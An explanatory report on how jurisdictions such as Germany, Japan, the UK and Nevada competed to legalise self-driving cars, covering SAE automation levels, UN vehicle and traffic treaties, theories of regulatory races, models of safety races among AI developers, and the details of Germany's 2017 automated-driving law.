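# Competition between jurisdictions to legalise self-driving cars, and its effect on safety standards

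## Levels of automation and the two permissions a self-driving car needs

A self-driving car can do all the driving itself, at least on some roads and at some speeds, without the person in the driver's seat watching the road. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system. Since 2011 several governments, including Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and a number of American states, have tried to be early in legalising such cars on public roads, hoping to gain investment, test fleets and some prestige. Adjusting rules to attract such things is usually called regulatory competition, and the common worry is that each government will weaken its safety requirements to stay ahead of the others. Whether that happened with self-driving cars matters outside the car industry, because countries now also compete to host the developers of frontier AI (the most capable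 general-purpose models).

"Legalising self-driving cars" covers several different actions, and a government can take one of them and announce a world first without having any self-driving cars on its roads.

### One traffic jam at three levels

Most laws use the scale of automation published by SAE International, an American engineers' association. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). Jurisdictions compete over Levels 2, 3 and 4.

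Suppose a woman is driving on a motorway in heavy traffic that has slowed to 40 km/h. A motorcycle has fallen over in her lane some way ahead.

At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and react to hazards, such as a motorcycle, if the car doesn't. If neither reacts, the law treats the crash much as it would if the driver had been steering by hand. The maker may also be liable if the product was defective, as it would be with brakes or tyres.

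At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away and read her email because the system is now responsible for spotting the motorcycle. Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* describes the first UN rule for such systems, which began with almost exactly this situation. It covered motorway driving below 60 km/h, with the system in primary control and the driver able to respond to a takeover request. Those limits of road and speed are an example of an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places for which the maker designed the system. When the jam clears and the traffic speeds up, the car is about to leave its domain, so it issues a transition demand, which is a request that she take back the driving. If she has fallen asleep and doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which in a jam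 may mean little more than slowing to a halt with the hazard lights on.

At Level 4, high automation, nobody needs to be ready to take over. The owner can sleep during the trip, or wait at home while the car comes to fetch her. The car still drives itself only within its domain, which may exclude snow, for example, and it must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the edge of that domain.

National law determines who is responsible for a crash at Levels 3 and 4. The SAE scale doesn't settle this, but it affects which answers are reasonable. If a driver is lawfully reading her email when her Level 3 car hits a motorcycle, it would be odd to punish her for not watching, and responsibility shifts towards the maker. If she had ignored the car's demand to take over, it shifts back to her. The case is harder if the crash happens a few seconds after the demand, while she is still preparing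 to take over. At Level 4 there may be no driver to charge with careless driving, so the law has to hold the maker, the company that operates the car, or its registered owner responsible instead. Compensation is partly separate from blame, because in many countries an insurer pays the victim first and argues about fault afterwards.

For lawmakers, the big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 car needs no new traffic law, because the person in the driver's seat is still driving it.

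### Traffic law and vehicle law

A Level 3 or Level 4 car needs two permissions: one under traffic law, for a person to stop driving while the car is moving, and one under vehicle law, for the car to be sold or registered. Different officials usually handle the two, even at the UN, where the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) oversees the treaties on how people drive and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) oversees the rules on how manufacturers build cars. Both meet in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

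In Germany, the two permissions arrived four and a half years apart. From June 2017, traffic law let a driver turn away from the road while a Level 3 system drove. But the UN rule under which an authority could approve such a system did not come into force until January 2021, and the first German approval followed in December of that year. Until then, no car on the market allowed German drivers to use this right.

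A carmaker might also hold approval for a Level 3 system and sell the car in a country whose traffic law still requires drivers to watch the road. A driver who relied on the system there would be committing an offence, even though the system itself was legal equipment. The British government set out both requirements in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), which made the deployment of automated vehicles subject to "vehicle type approval and domestic rules on use".

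### Type approval and self-certification

Countries grant the vehicle permission in two quite different ways.

Under type approval, a government authority checks a vehicle's design before the maker may sell it. The maker submits the design and sample vehicles, a testing body checks them against the applicable rules, and the authority issues a certificate that covers every car built to that design. The maker must then show that the cars it produces continue to match the approved design. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom use type approval, though the United Kingdom runs two schemes because Northern Ireland follows the EU's. China also requires government approval before sale, against its own national standards.

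Under the American system of self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and starts selling it. After cars go on sale, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall.

For ordinary parts such as seat belts the two systems may end up in a similar place. For a new technology they diverge sharply, because of what each does when no rule exists yet. An approval authority with no rule to test against has nothing to certify, so a new kind of system stays off the market until somebody writes the rule or grants a special exemption. Under self-certification, a feature that no standard mentions needs no declaration and meets no barrier. When Nevada legislated in 2011, no federal standard covered automated driving systems, and so a car that kept its steering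 wheel, pedals and other standard equipment already had its vehicle permission. Traffic law, which in the United States belongs to the states, was the only piece left. (A car without a steering wheel was another matter, since several federal standards took one for granted.)

A missing rule delays the car in Germany and helps it in Nevada. An American state may therefore have moved faster than Germany more because it had no legal barrier than because it decided to lower one.

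### The 1958 and 1998 Agreements

Two UN treaties connect these national systems. People in the trade know both by their dates.

The 1958 Agreement is for countries that use type approval. Its parties adopt UN Regulations, each covering one part or function of a vehicle, and each country chooses which Regulations to apply. Once one country approves a product under a Regulation, every other country applying that Regulation must accept the approval. This mutual recognition is the agreement's important feature, and the full title in the United Nations treaty list includes the phrase "reciprocal recognition of approvals". The list shows 60 parties, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, Germany applies 168 UN Regulations and its symbol is E1, which German-approved parts carry worldwide.

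The United States and China are not parties to the 1958 Agreement. The American regulator issues no approvals, so it has none to exchange. The 1998 Agreement therefore lets countries write common technical rules, called Global Technical Regulations, without promising to accept each other's certificates. A country that votes for a regulation must put it through its own lawmaking process but may still decline to adopt it. The agreement has 40 parties, according to the United Nations. According to the Dutch government's public Treaty Database, the United States ratified it in July 1999, and the United Kingdom and China are also parties. Germany and Japan are members too.

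Mutual recognition matters a good deal for competition between governments because a single approval can open dozens of markets. If Germany approves a Level 3 system under a UN Regulation, Japan has to accept the vehicle if it applies the same Regulation, even if it thinks the German testers are too lax. Mutual recognition covers only the vehicle permission, so each country still decides whether its own drivers may look away from the road.

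| | Approval before sale | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement | 1949 Geneva Convention | 1968 Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2018 |
| United States | No, self-certification | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes, own standards | No | Yes | Hong Kong and Macao only | No |

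### The treaties that required a driver

The last two columns concern traffic law. Two treaties share the title "Convention on Road Traffic", one concluded in Geneva in 1949 and the other in Vienna in 1968. The recent amendments on automation were made to the Vienna treaty, but popular accounts regularly confuse the two, usually by attributing the amendments to the Geneva treaty.

Both treaties were written on the assumption that vehicles have human drivers. Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) provides that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", and Article 1 defines a driver as a person. Article 8(5) adds that every driver must "at all times be able to control his vehicle", and Article 13 repeats this requirement in connection with speed and manoeuvres. Article 3 requires member countries to keep their own rules of the road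 consistent with these provisions, so the treaty affects domestic law as well as cross-border trips. Article 8 of the older Geneva treaty, which the British government printed as the Foreign Office's *Convention on Road Traffic* (1958), similarly requires every vehicle to have a driver who is in control at all times.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be in control of their vehicles at all times. It was not intended to ban self-driving cars, but a law that lets drivers stop paying attention is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The convention's members dealt with the problem in two steps.

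Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed the earlier change, a new paragraph 5bis in Article 8. The English text appears in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), the Dutch official treaty journal. It covers "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven", and treats such a system as compatible with the driver's duty of control if either of two things is true:

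- the system meets the UN's vehicle rules, meaning those made under the 1958 or 1998 Agreement; or
- the driver can override it or switch it off.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the Convention on Road Traffic* gives the date of entry into force as 23 March 2016. A UNECE statement, reprinted as International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, announced that technologies "transferring driving tasks to the vehicle" would now be explicitly allowed in traffic. But the amendment didn't change the first paragraph of Article 8, so every vehicle still needed a driver. This accommodated Level 3, where a person sits ready to take over, but did very little for Level 4.

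The two conditions were alternatives, so a system with an off switch satisfied the treaty without meeting any UN technical rule. The amendment removed an obstacle without replacing it with a safety requirement.

The later change dealt with the missing driver. Eight governments (Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland) set it out in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). Their new Article 34 bis treats the driver requirement as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, provided the system complies with

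- the country's own technical regulations and any applicable international ones, and
- "domestic legislation governing operation".

Those conditions write the two permissions, under vehicle law and traffic law, into a treaty. Under the amendment, an automated driving system must exercise "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. This includes steering and controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres, according to the text that Parliament received as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). A lane-keeping system that leaves the monitoring to a person does not qualify as an automated driving system.

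Its final sentence limits the whole article to the territory of the country whose rules apply. The eight governments explained that no country would have to accept automated driving systems, or act to prevent them, "merely because another party allows them". They deliberately chose the opposite of mutual recognition. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, the article took effect on 14 July 2022.

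The treaties' driver rules held countries back less than their wording suggests. The status page for the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* of 1968 lists neither Japan nor the United States as a party. Both belong to the 1949 *Convention on Road Traffic*, whose status page shows amendments to Article 8 proposed in 2015 and 2016 but no acceptance. The old driver rule therefore still stands in the 1949 treaty, and Nevada and Japan legislated under it anyway. Britain belongs to both treaties, and the Department for Transport maintained that both had always been flexible enough and that Article 34 bis was therefore "merely clarificatory" for Britain.

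Germany seems to be the only country that may have timed its laws to the treaty. It helped propose the 2016 amendment and passed its Level 3 law the year after. Its law on driverless vehicles came into force in July 2021, almost a year before Article 34 bis did. WP.1 had already adopted the article's text when the German law took effect, so Germany was anticipating a change that most members expected rather than defying the treaty. The conventions left each country to decide how safe an automated car had to be. Any minimum safety standard had to come from vehicle law, and the UN had no such rule for driverless cars until WP.29 adopted one on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

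### Who was first, and at what

Five jurisdictional "firsts" are often cited, but for different things. Some concern traffic law, one concerns vehicle approval, and the British one was an announcement, made when Germany and Japan already had Level 3 laws in force. None was the first driverless service. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, nine months before Germany's driverless law.

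| Date | Jurisdiction | What it was first to do | What was still missing on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Nevada | Pass a law authorising automated cars on public roads | The state's detailed rules, which followed in 2012 |
| June 2017 | Germany | Bring into force a national traffic law letting drivers turn away from the road while a Level 3 system drives | Any approved Level 3 car, until December 2021 |
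| November 2020 | Japan | Approve a Level 3 car, Honda's Legend | Cars in customers' hands, until March 2021 |
| April 2021 | United Kingdom | Announce that it would regulate self-driving at low speed on motorways | Any car that a British driver could lawfully stop watching |
| July 2021 | Germany | Bring into force a national law for regular Level 4 service without a driver, in approved areas | The detailed ordinance, which followed in 2022, and any vehicle approved under the law |

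## How competition between jurisdictions can lower or raise safety standards

A government that wants to be the first to legalise self-driving cars can either write a good rule quickly or write a weak one. Economists and lawyers have argued for most of a century about whether competition between jurisdictions encourages good rules or weak ones, but they have mostly considered town budgets, company charters and vehicle emissions.

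### Towns, and states as laboratories

The favourable view of competition owes most to the American economist Charles Tiebout. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that people reveal which public services they want by moving, even though as voters they have a reason to understate what they want and let others pay. A family with children picks the suburb with good schools, and a golfer picks the one with a municipal course. If there are many towns, and people know what each one offers and can move freely, they get roughly the mix of taxes and services they want, much as they would when buying goods in a market.

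Tiebout's theory relies on strong assumptions, including that everybody lives on dividends, so jobs tie nobody to a town, and that no town's choices affect its neighbours. Tiebout admitted that the second assumption often fails. A town's elms are safer if the next town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and its residents are worse off if the next town's police are bad. Where such spillovers are large, Tiebout thought, "some form of integration may be indicated". Bewley (1981) was harsher in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, concluding that a rigorous version of the theory works only under assumptions that make public services "essentially private". Bewley gave a series of examples in which relaxing those assumptions breaks the result.

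A more basic problem with applying Tiebout's model to self-driving cars is that it assumes people who move to a town will live under its rules. A company that chooses where to test its cars is choosing rules for other people, such as local pedestrians.

Another argument for competition is that states can learn from each other's experiments, which doesn't require anyone to move. In 1932, when the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that restricted entry into the ice business, Justice Louis Brandeis argued in *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories* that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Self-driving cars mostly meet that condition, since a car that crashes in Phoenix hurts people in Phoenix. But other states learn very little if the state that allows testing doesn't make companies report crashes.

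### The race to the bottom

In a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, described how competition had led American states to give up their limits on the size and powers of companies. He called it a race "not of diligence but of laxity". For much of the nineteenth century, states capped a company's capital and restricted its right to own shares in other companies. New Jersey was the first to grant a general right to own such shares, and made it unconditional in 1893. New York loosened its own law in 1890, 1892 and 1901, but companies kept leaving. In the first seven months of 1899, New Jersey chartered 1,336 companies with authorised capital of more than two billion dollars.

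Brandeis thought the big industrial states still believed in the limits but had decided that insisting on them was futile, because a company could take out a New Jersey charter and go on doing all its business in New York. New York would have the giant companies either way, and by giving in it kept at least some of the fees and control. Opponents of AI regulation now say something similar about whole countries.

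That account depends on New York having to accept companies chartered in New Jersey. Mutual recognition of vehicle approvals similarly requires a strict country to accept vehicles approved elsewhere. But traffic law applies only within each jurisdiction, so Nevada's permission to stop watching the road is not valid in California.

Delaware later took over New Jersey's role, and most of the theory of the race to the bottom comes from the debate that followed. Both sides agree that companies choose the state whose laws suit them, but they disagree about whether managers or shareholders control that choice. If managers control it, and prefer laws that protect them from shareholders, a state that wants the fees will write laws for managers. If shareholders have control, because they vote on a move or pay less for shares in a badly governed company, the state will write laws that make companies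 more valuable.

Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, reviewed the evidence and found it "almost necessarily inconclusive". Share prices rise by about 1% when a company announces a change in its state of incorporation, which seems to support the view that competition benefits shareholders. However, shareholders have to approve these moves, so managers may never propose moves that would hurt shareholders.

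It isn't clear that states compete much to attract incorporations. Kahan and Ehud Kamar have argued that only Delaware makes a serious effort, since most other states would earn little from winning. Kahan does allow for niche competitors. Nevada attracts some firms that want very lax law, and in 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax, an annual charge on companies, from $85 to $11,100. Other scholars think several states are competing. Roe (2003) argued in *Delaware's Competition* that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which can take over any issue that gets big enough.

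After decades of research, specialists still disagree about who is competing in the textbook case of regulatory competition. A list of governments that each announced a "first" in self-driving is weaker evidence of competition than that research, because the governments may have been racing each other or responding separately to the same technology.

### The pull of large, strict markets

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state whose limits on car exhaust were stricter than the rest of the country's. California was too big a market to give up, so carmakers built cleaner cars for it. A carmaker that has already paid for a cleaner engine has less reason to fight the same limit elsewhere, and may even welcome it if rivals don't have one yet. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay introducing a volume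 that grew out of Vogel's book *Trading Up*, says that "virtually all scholars" who have examined the question dispute that global competition produces a race to the bottom.

In *The Brussels Effect*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2012) similarly argued that EU rules spread to other countries without any treaty, because companies adopt them to keep their European customers. Two of the conditions this requires matter a lot for cars. First, the rules must apply to something that can't leave, such as European consumers, rather than money that investors can take out of Europe. Second, companies must find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a different one for each market.

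Self-driving cars fit the first condition in part. Customers don't move, but companies can test their cars anywhere with decent roads, so governments will probably be more lenient on testing than on sales. Self-driving cars seem to fit the second condition less well. An automated driving system is largely software, which the maker can enable in Germany and disable at the French border. Extra sensors and backup brakes are harder to vary by country. A strict market may therefore raise the quality of the hardware everywhere but have little effect on what other countries allow the software to do.

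Most of the statistical evidence is about pollution. Neumayer and Perkins, in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that exported more cars and car parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. This is only an association, but it is the one Vogel's theory predicts. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used each state's industrial spending on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 to test whether California's lead extended beyond cars. They found "at best a minor role for California".

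The two results are compatible if trade strengthens rules about products more than rules about how factories operate. A car sold in California has to meet California's exhaust limit wherever it is built, while smoke from the factory affects only people nearby. By the same reasoning, trade should do less to strengthen labour standards than to tighten exhaust limits, because a buyer can't tell from the car how many hours its assemblers worked. Safety rules for automated driving are product rules, so trade should be more likely to strengthen them.

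### A worked example

Whether competition lowers or raises safety standards depends on whether the business a jurisdiction gains by being lenient is worth more than the harm it suffers as a result. Suppose two jurisdictions compete for an industry worth 6. If their rules are equally strict, each gets half, and if one is more lenient, it gets the whole industry. Leniency also causes harm, such as crashes, which costs the lenient jurisdiction 2. A jurisdiction that relaxes its rules alone therefore gains 3 in business and loses 2 to harm, so competition lowers standards in this example.

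If both governments are strict, each gets 3. If both are lenient, each gets 3 minus 2, which is 1. If only one is lenient, it gets 6 minus 2, which is 4, and the other gets nothing. Each government therefore does better by being lenient, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other is strict, and 1 rather than 0 if the other is lenient. So both choose leniency and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

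Small changes to the assumptions reverse this, and then reverse it again:

| Assumptions | Both strict | One lenient (lenient, strict) | Both lenient | What each government chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 2, all at home | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Leniency |
| Harm of 4, all at home | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | −1, −1 | Strictness |
| Harm of 4, half of it abroad | 3, 3 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 | Leniency |
| Harm of 4, half of it abroad, and leniency attracts no firms | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | Strictness |

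In the first three rows, leniency brings in an extra 3 of industry, so a government chooses it whenever the harm it suffers at home is less than 3, regardless of the harm it causes abroad. The third row is the worst because the total harm is as large as in the second row, but each government suffers only half of the harm it causes.

In the last row, firms need an approval that no single government can waive, such as one under a common UN rule. Moving to a lenient jurisdiction doesn't exempt them, so the industry stays evenly split and leniency brings only harm. This is the hopeful case for type approval, but it assumes that someone sets the common rule at a decent level and that makers can't seek out an easier approval authority. Where countries must recognise each other's approvals, a maker can still pick the authority it expects to be easiest, which moves the competition from legislatures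 to testing authorities.

The example also allows only for relaxations that do harm. If automated cars turn out to crash less than human drivers do, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths. A government that drops a useless requirement isn't lowering safety.

### Races that take time

In the example, each government decides once. Real competitors watch each other and adjust. A small literature on technology races, written with AI developers in mind, covers this behaviour.

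Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of 100 teams that race in pairs for a large prize. Some teams always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. Careless teams work faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example) but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. Teams tend to imitate whoever is doing better, and the simulation tracks which behaviour spreads.

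Take a short race, in which the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams also share it, but they get there 1.5 times as fast and keep it only if they avoid a setback. Write *s* for the speed advantage and *p* for the probability of a setback. The teams are collectively better off being careful when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

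*p* > 1 − 1/*s*,

which for *s* = 1.5 means a risk above 0.33.

Whether carefulness actually spreads is a separate matter. A careful team gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless team gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, which adds up to three times as much before counting speed and setbacks. Carefulness therefore wins out only when 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

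*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

a risk above 0.78.

Han and colleagues found that regulation helps when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78. In this range, the teams would all do better by being careful, but they drift into carelessness anyway. At higher levels of risk, fear makes teams careful without regulation, and at lower levels, regulation delays a prize that was worth the risk. The range widens when more than two teams compete in each race.

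In a very long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize, and careful teams tend to dominate. When the risk is fairly low, these teams are more careful than is good for them, so the recommendation is instead to encourage risk-taking.

I would not apply these thresholds to cars. "Social welfare" in the model is the average payoff of the racing teams, so a team that takes risks mostly risks its own winnings. The model leaves out pedestrians, and counting them would make regulation worthwhile at risks much lower than 0.33. The distinction between short and long races is more useful. The prize for passing the first self-driving law is largely publicity, while factories and taxi services bring in money year after year. If governments care mainly about that long-term income, they have less reason to cut corners to be first.

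In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which people played a similar game for money (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies; the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. But a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

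The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. (The paper contradicts itself on whether the 10% group played Unsafe more or less than the others.)

The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that players copied their rivals. In the two fullest statistical models, a player who had just played Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one model (p = 0.048), and by somewhat less in the other, where the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.113).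 Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates go slightly the other way, with leaders more inclined to choose it again.

The experiment offers decent evidence that people respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, but only slight evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Players' Unsafe moves did not endanger other players or bystanders. Legislatures also act much more slowly than the players did, and have to explain their decisions afterwards.

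### What to look for in the record

These theories disagree about things that one can check.

| What to check | Points to a race to the bottom | Points to learning, or to an upward pull |
|---|---|---|
| What the early laws required | Few duties, and fewer than governments later agreed on together | Insurance, data recording, liability or prior approval from the start |
| Whether firms moved | Firms leave a strict place for a lenient one because of its rules | Firms stay, or follow customers, engineers and good weather |
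| What later movers did | They undercut the leader | They copy the stricter rules, or wait for results |
| Which way amendments went | A government drops a limit because a rival did | A government relaxes a limit after tests, or tightens one after a crash |
| What happened on the road | More harm under looser rules, for similar cars and roads | No such difference |

A race to the bottom means that jurisdictions set lower standards than they would choose together. Legalisation alone does not prove that this happened, because any law that lets a driver look away is looser than one that forbids it. The early laws can instead be compared with the UN rules, which are the nearest thing to a record of standards the jurisdictions chose together. The comparison is imperfect, because the same governments negotiated those rules with the same industries in mind.

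A race requires firms to respond to governments' rules and governments to respond to firms' moves, so a firm's move alone isn't enough to show one. Uber's transfer of test cars from San Francisco to Arizona in 2016 is the usual example of a company fleeing regulation, but it doesn't show that Arizona changed its rules to attract the company or that California loosened its rules in response.

Later legalisations and amendments are probably the best evidence of how competition affects standards, because they show governments reacting to one another. If Japan raises a speed limit for automated driving six months after Germany does, it may fear losing business, or it may have learned from the German test results. The reasons officials gave at the time help a little, though they are unlikely to admit to lowering standards to compete. It is more useful to check whether the government added new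 duties along with the new freedom, since one that only wanted to attract firms would have had no reason to do so.

Crash records are the hardest evidence to use in judging how competition affects safety standards. A country with a weak law and only forty self-driving cars may go years without a serious crash. Makers may also build well above the legal minimum for their own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. A country can therefore have a low crash rate despite a weak law, and the weakness would show only when a less careful company arrived.

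## Germany and Japan: national laws passed before the international rule

Germany changed its traffic law in 2017, and Japan in 2020, to let drivers look away from the road while the car drove itself. Both acted before the first UN rule for such cars, UN Regulation No. 157, came into force in January 2021. But Germany made this permission conditional on the UN rule, which did not yet exist, and Japan wrote its own vehicle standard while its officials were helping to write the UN's.

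### What the German law of 2017 allows

The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, considered relying on a Level 3 system while driving legally inadmissible, or at least problematic, before two legal changes. The Vienna Convention changed in 2016, and Germany amended its Road Traffic Act with effect from 21 June 2017.

Its core is section 1b, whose wording appears in the legal publisher Haufe's *§§ 1–6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*. A driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over again without delay if

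- the system asks for it, or
- the driver notices, or obvious circumstances should make the driver notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

In German law, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, so the act doesn't set a number of seconds. Under section 1a, whoever switches the system on legally remains the driver, even while the car steers itself.

Section 1a also lists what the car must be able to do. It must control its own speed and steering, obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and let the driver override it or switch it off at any time. It must detect when the driver needs to take over, alert the driver early enough to do so, and warn against uses that its description rules out. The maker must make a binding declaration that the car meets these requirements.

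The act calls these systems "highly or fully automated", which is confusing because the SAE scale reserves "high automation" for Level 4. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), treats sections 1a and 1b as covering Level 3 only. A newer version of the text on the justice ministry's website, Gesetze im Internet, uses only "automated".

Section 63a requires the car to record its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a fault occurs. These records stop drivers from simply blaming the computer and help those who are telling the truth. Hoeren's *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten* (2018) gives the general retention period as six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

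The act left the basic structure of German liability alone. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody is at fault, including when the software fails. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing proper care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The main change was to section 12, which caps what a keeper owes without fault. Parliament doubled the cap for harm caused while an automated system is driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. This suggests that the government was not trying to attract carmakers by reducing what they would pay for accidents, although keepers and their insurers pay first.

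### The clause that tied the right to international rules

Under section 1a(3), the new rules give drivers these rights only in registered vehicles whose automated functions meet one of two conditions. The functions must either be "described in international regulations applicable within the scope of this Act" and comply with them, or have an EU type approval under Article 20 of Directive 2007/46/EC, which allows exemptions for new technologies that don't fit the existing rules.

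Suppose a carmaker had sold a traffic jam system in Germany in July 2017, and a driver using it had read her email and hit the car in front. Her car might have been legal, because an authority could approve a vehicle without an international rule for every function on board. But no UN rule described this function, so unless the maker held an exemption, section 1b gave her no right to look away, and a court could have found her negligent, just as it could with ordinary driver assistance.

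The exemption was a real but cumbersome alternative. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, writing when the amendment took effect, a maker had to apply to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which could give a provisional approval valid only in Germany. Approval for the whole EU needed the European Commission's permission. The directive also required evidence that the new technology was at least as safe as the existing rules demanded.

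In 2017 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked that cars should have to meet section 1a's list before anyone could register them. The federal government refused because EU law generally obliges Germany to register a car that another member state has approved, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017). It put the condition on the driver's rights instead. Approval by a lenient authority in another EU country could therefore bring a car onto German roads, but the driver still had to watch the road unless an authority had checked its automated driving function against detailed international requirements.

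The list in section 1a doesn't include the minimal risk manoeuvre or the check that the driver is available, both of which UN Regulation No. 157 requires, but the clause brings in those requirements by reference. Germany therefore required no less than the UN did, except conceivably through an exemption, and no maker had obtained one by the time the UN rule came into force.

### Objections to the 2017 law

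The drafting was hurried. The transport ministry sent out its draft late in the afternoon of 21 December 2016 and asked for comments by 5 January. The German Road Safety Council (DVR) complained in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf* (2017) that it could not consult its members properly over the holidays. The Bundestag, parliament's lower house, passed the bill on 30 March 2017. The parliamentary group of the governing Social Democrats (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion) announced it as the world's first law on automated driving in *Weltweit erstes Gesetz zum automatisierten Fahren heute im Bundestag beschlossen* (2017).

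The government expected automated driving to improve safety and traffic flow, strengthen innovation in Germany, and bring growth. Industry spoke more openly about getting ahead of other countries. The carmakers' association endorsed the aim of making Germany the lead market, according to Auto-Medienportal's *Automobilindustrie begrüßt neuen Rechtsrahmen für automatisiertes Fahren*. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, hoped in *Bundestag macht Weg frei für automatisiertes Fahren* (2017) that the "car nation" could take the world lead. The government also gave a reason that had little to do with competition. It wanted to make clear that drivers using Level 2 systems still had to watch the road, because makers were advertising these systems in ways that might mislead buyers.

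The Bundesrat thought the draft law put too much risk on drivers. It asked what counts as an "obvious" sign that the driver should take over, which depends on how closely drivers must watch the road. If they must keep watching, a speed sign that the car has failed to detect is obvious. If they need to watch only now and then, sudden snowfall might be. If they can turn away completely, the need to take over is obvious only when all the dashboard warning lights are flashing.

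At a committee hearing recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 101. Sitzung* (2017), Markus Schäpe of the motoring club ADAC wanted the law to state explicitly that drivers may look away from the road. He also objected to letting manufacturers decide whether drivers get five, ten or twenty seconds' warning to take back control.

Parliament acted on some of this. The final act states the right explicitly, and replaces a warning "in good time" with one that leaves "sufficient time in reserve". It also requires the car to warn the driver of misuse, as the law professor Eric Hilgendorf had suggested after seeing videos of Tesla drivers climbing around in the back seat. The act did not define "obvious" or specify a number of seconds. The UN rule, which came later, requires at least ten seconds' warning before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

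Another dispute was over who defines the system's intended use. The driver may rely on the system only for that use, and the maker writes the description of it. The Bundesrat found this very worrying because liability depends on the description. A maker could describe the use too broadly and put people in danger, or so narrowly that almost any crash would be the driver's fault. The Bundesregierung dismissed the danger of narrow descriptions, because a maker that ruled out most uses would have little to sell. Gleiss Lutz responded to the concern about broad ones by pointing out that the description has legal force only once the authority has approved the function, and that the authority can restrict it. This is a good answer as long as the authority reviews the function properly.

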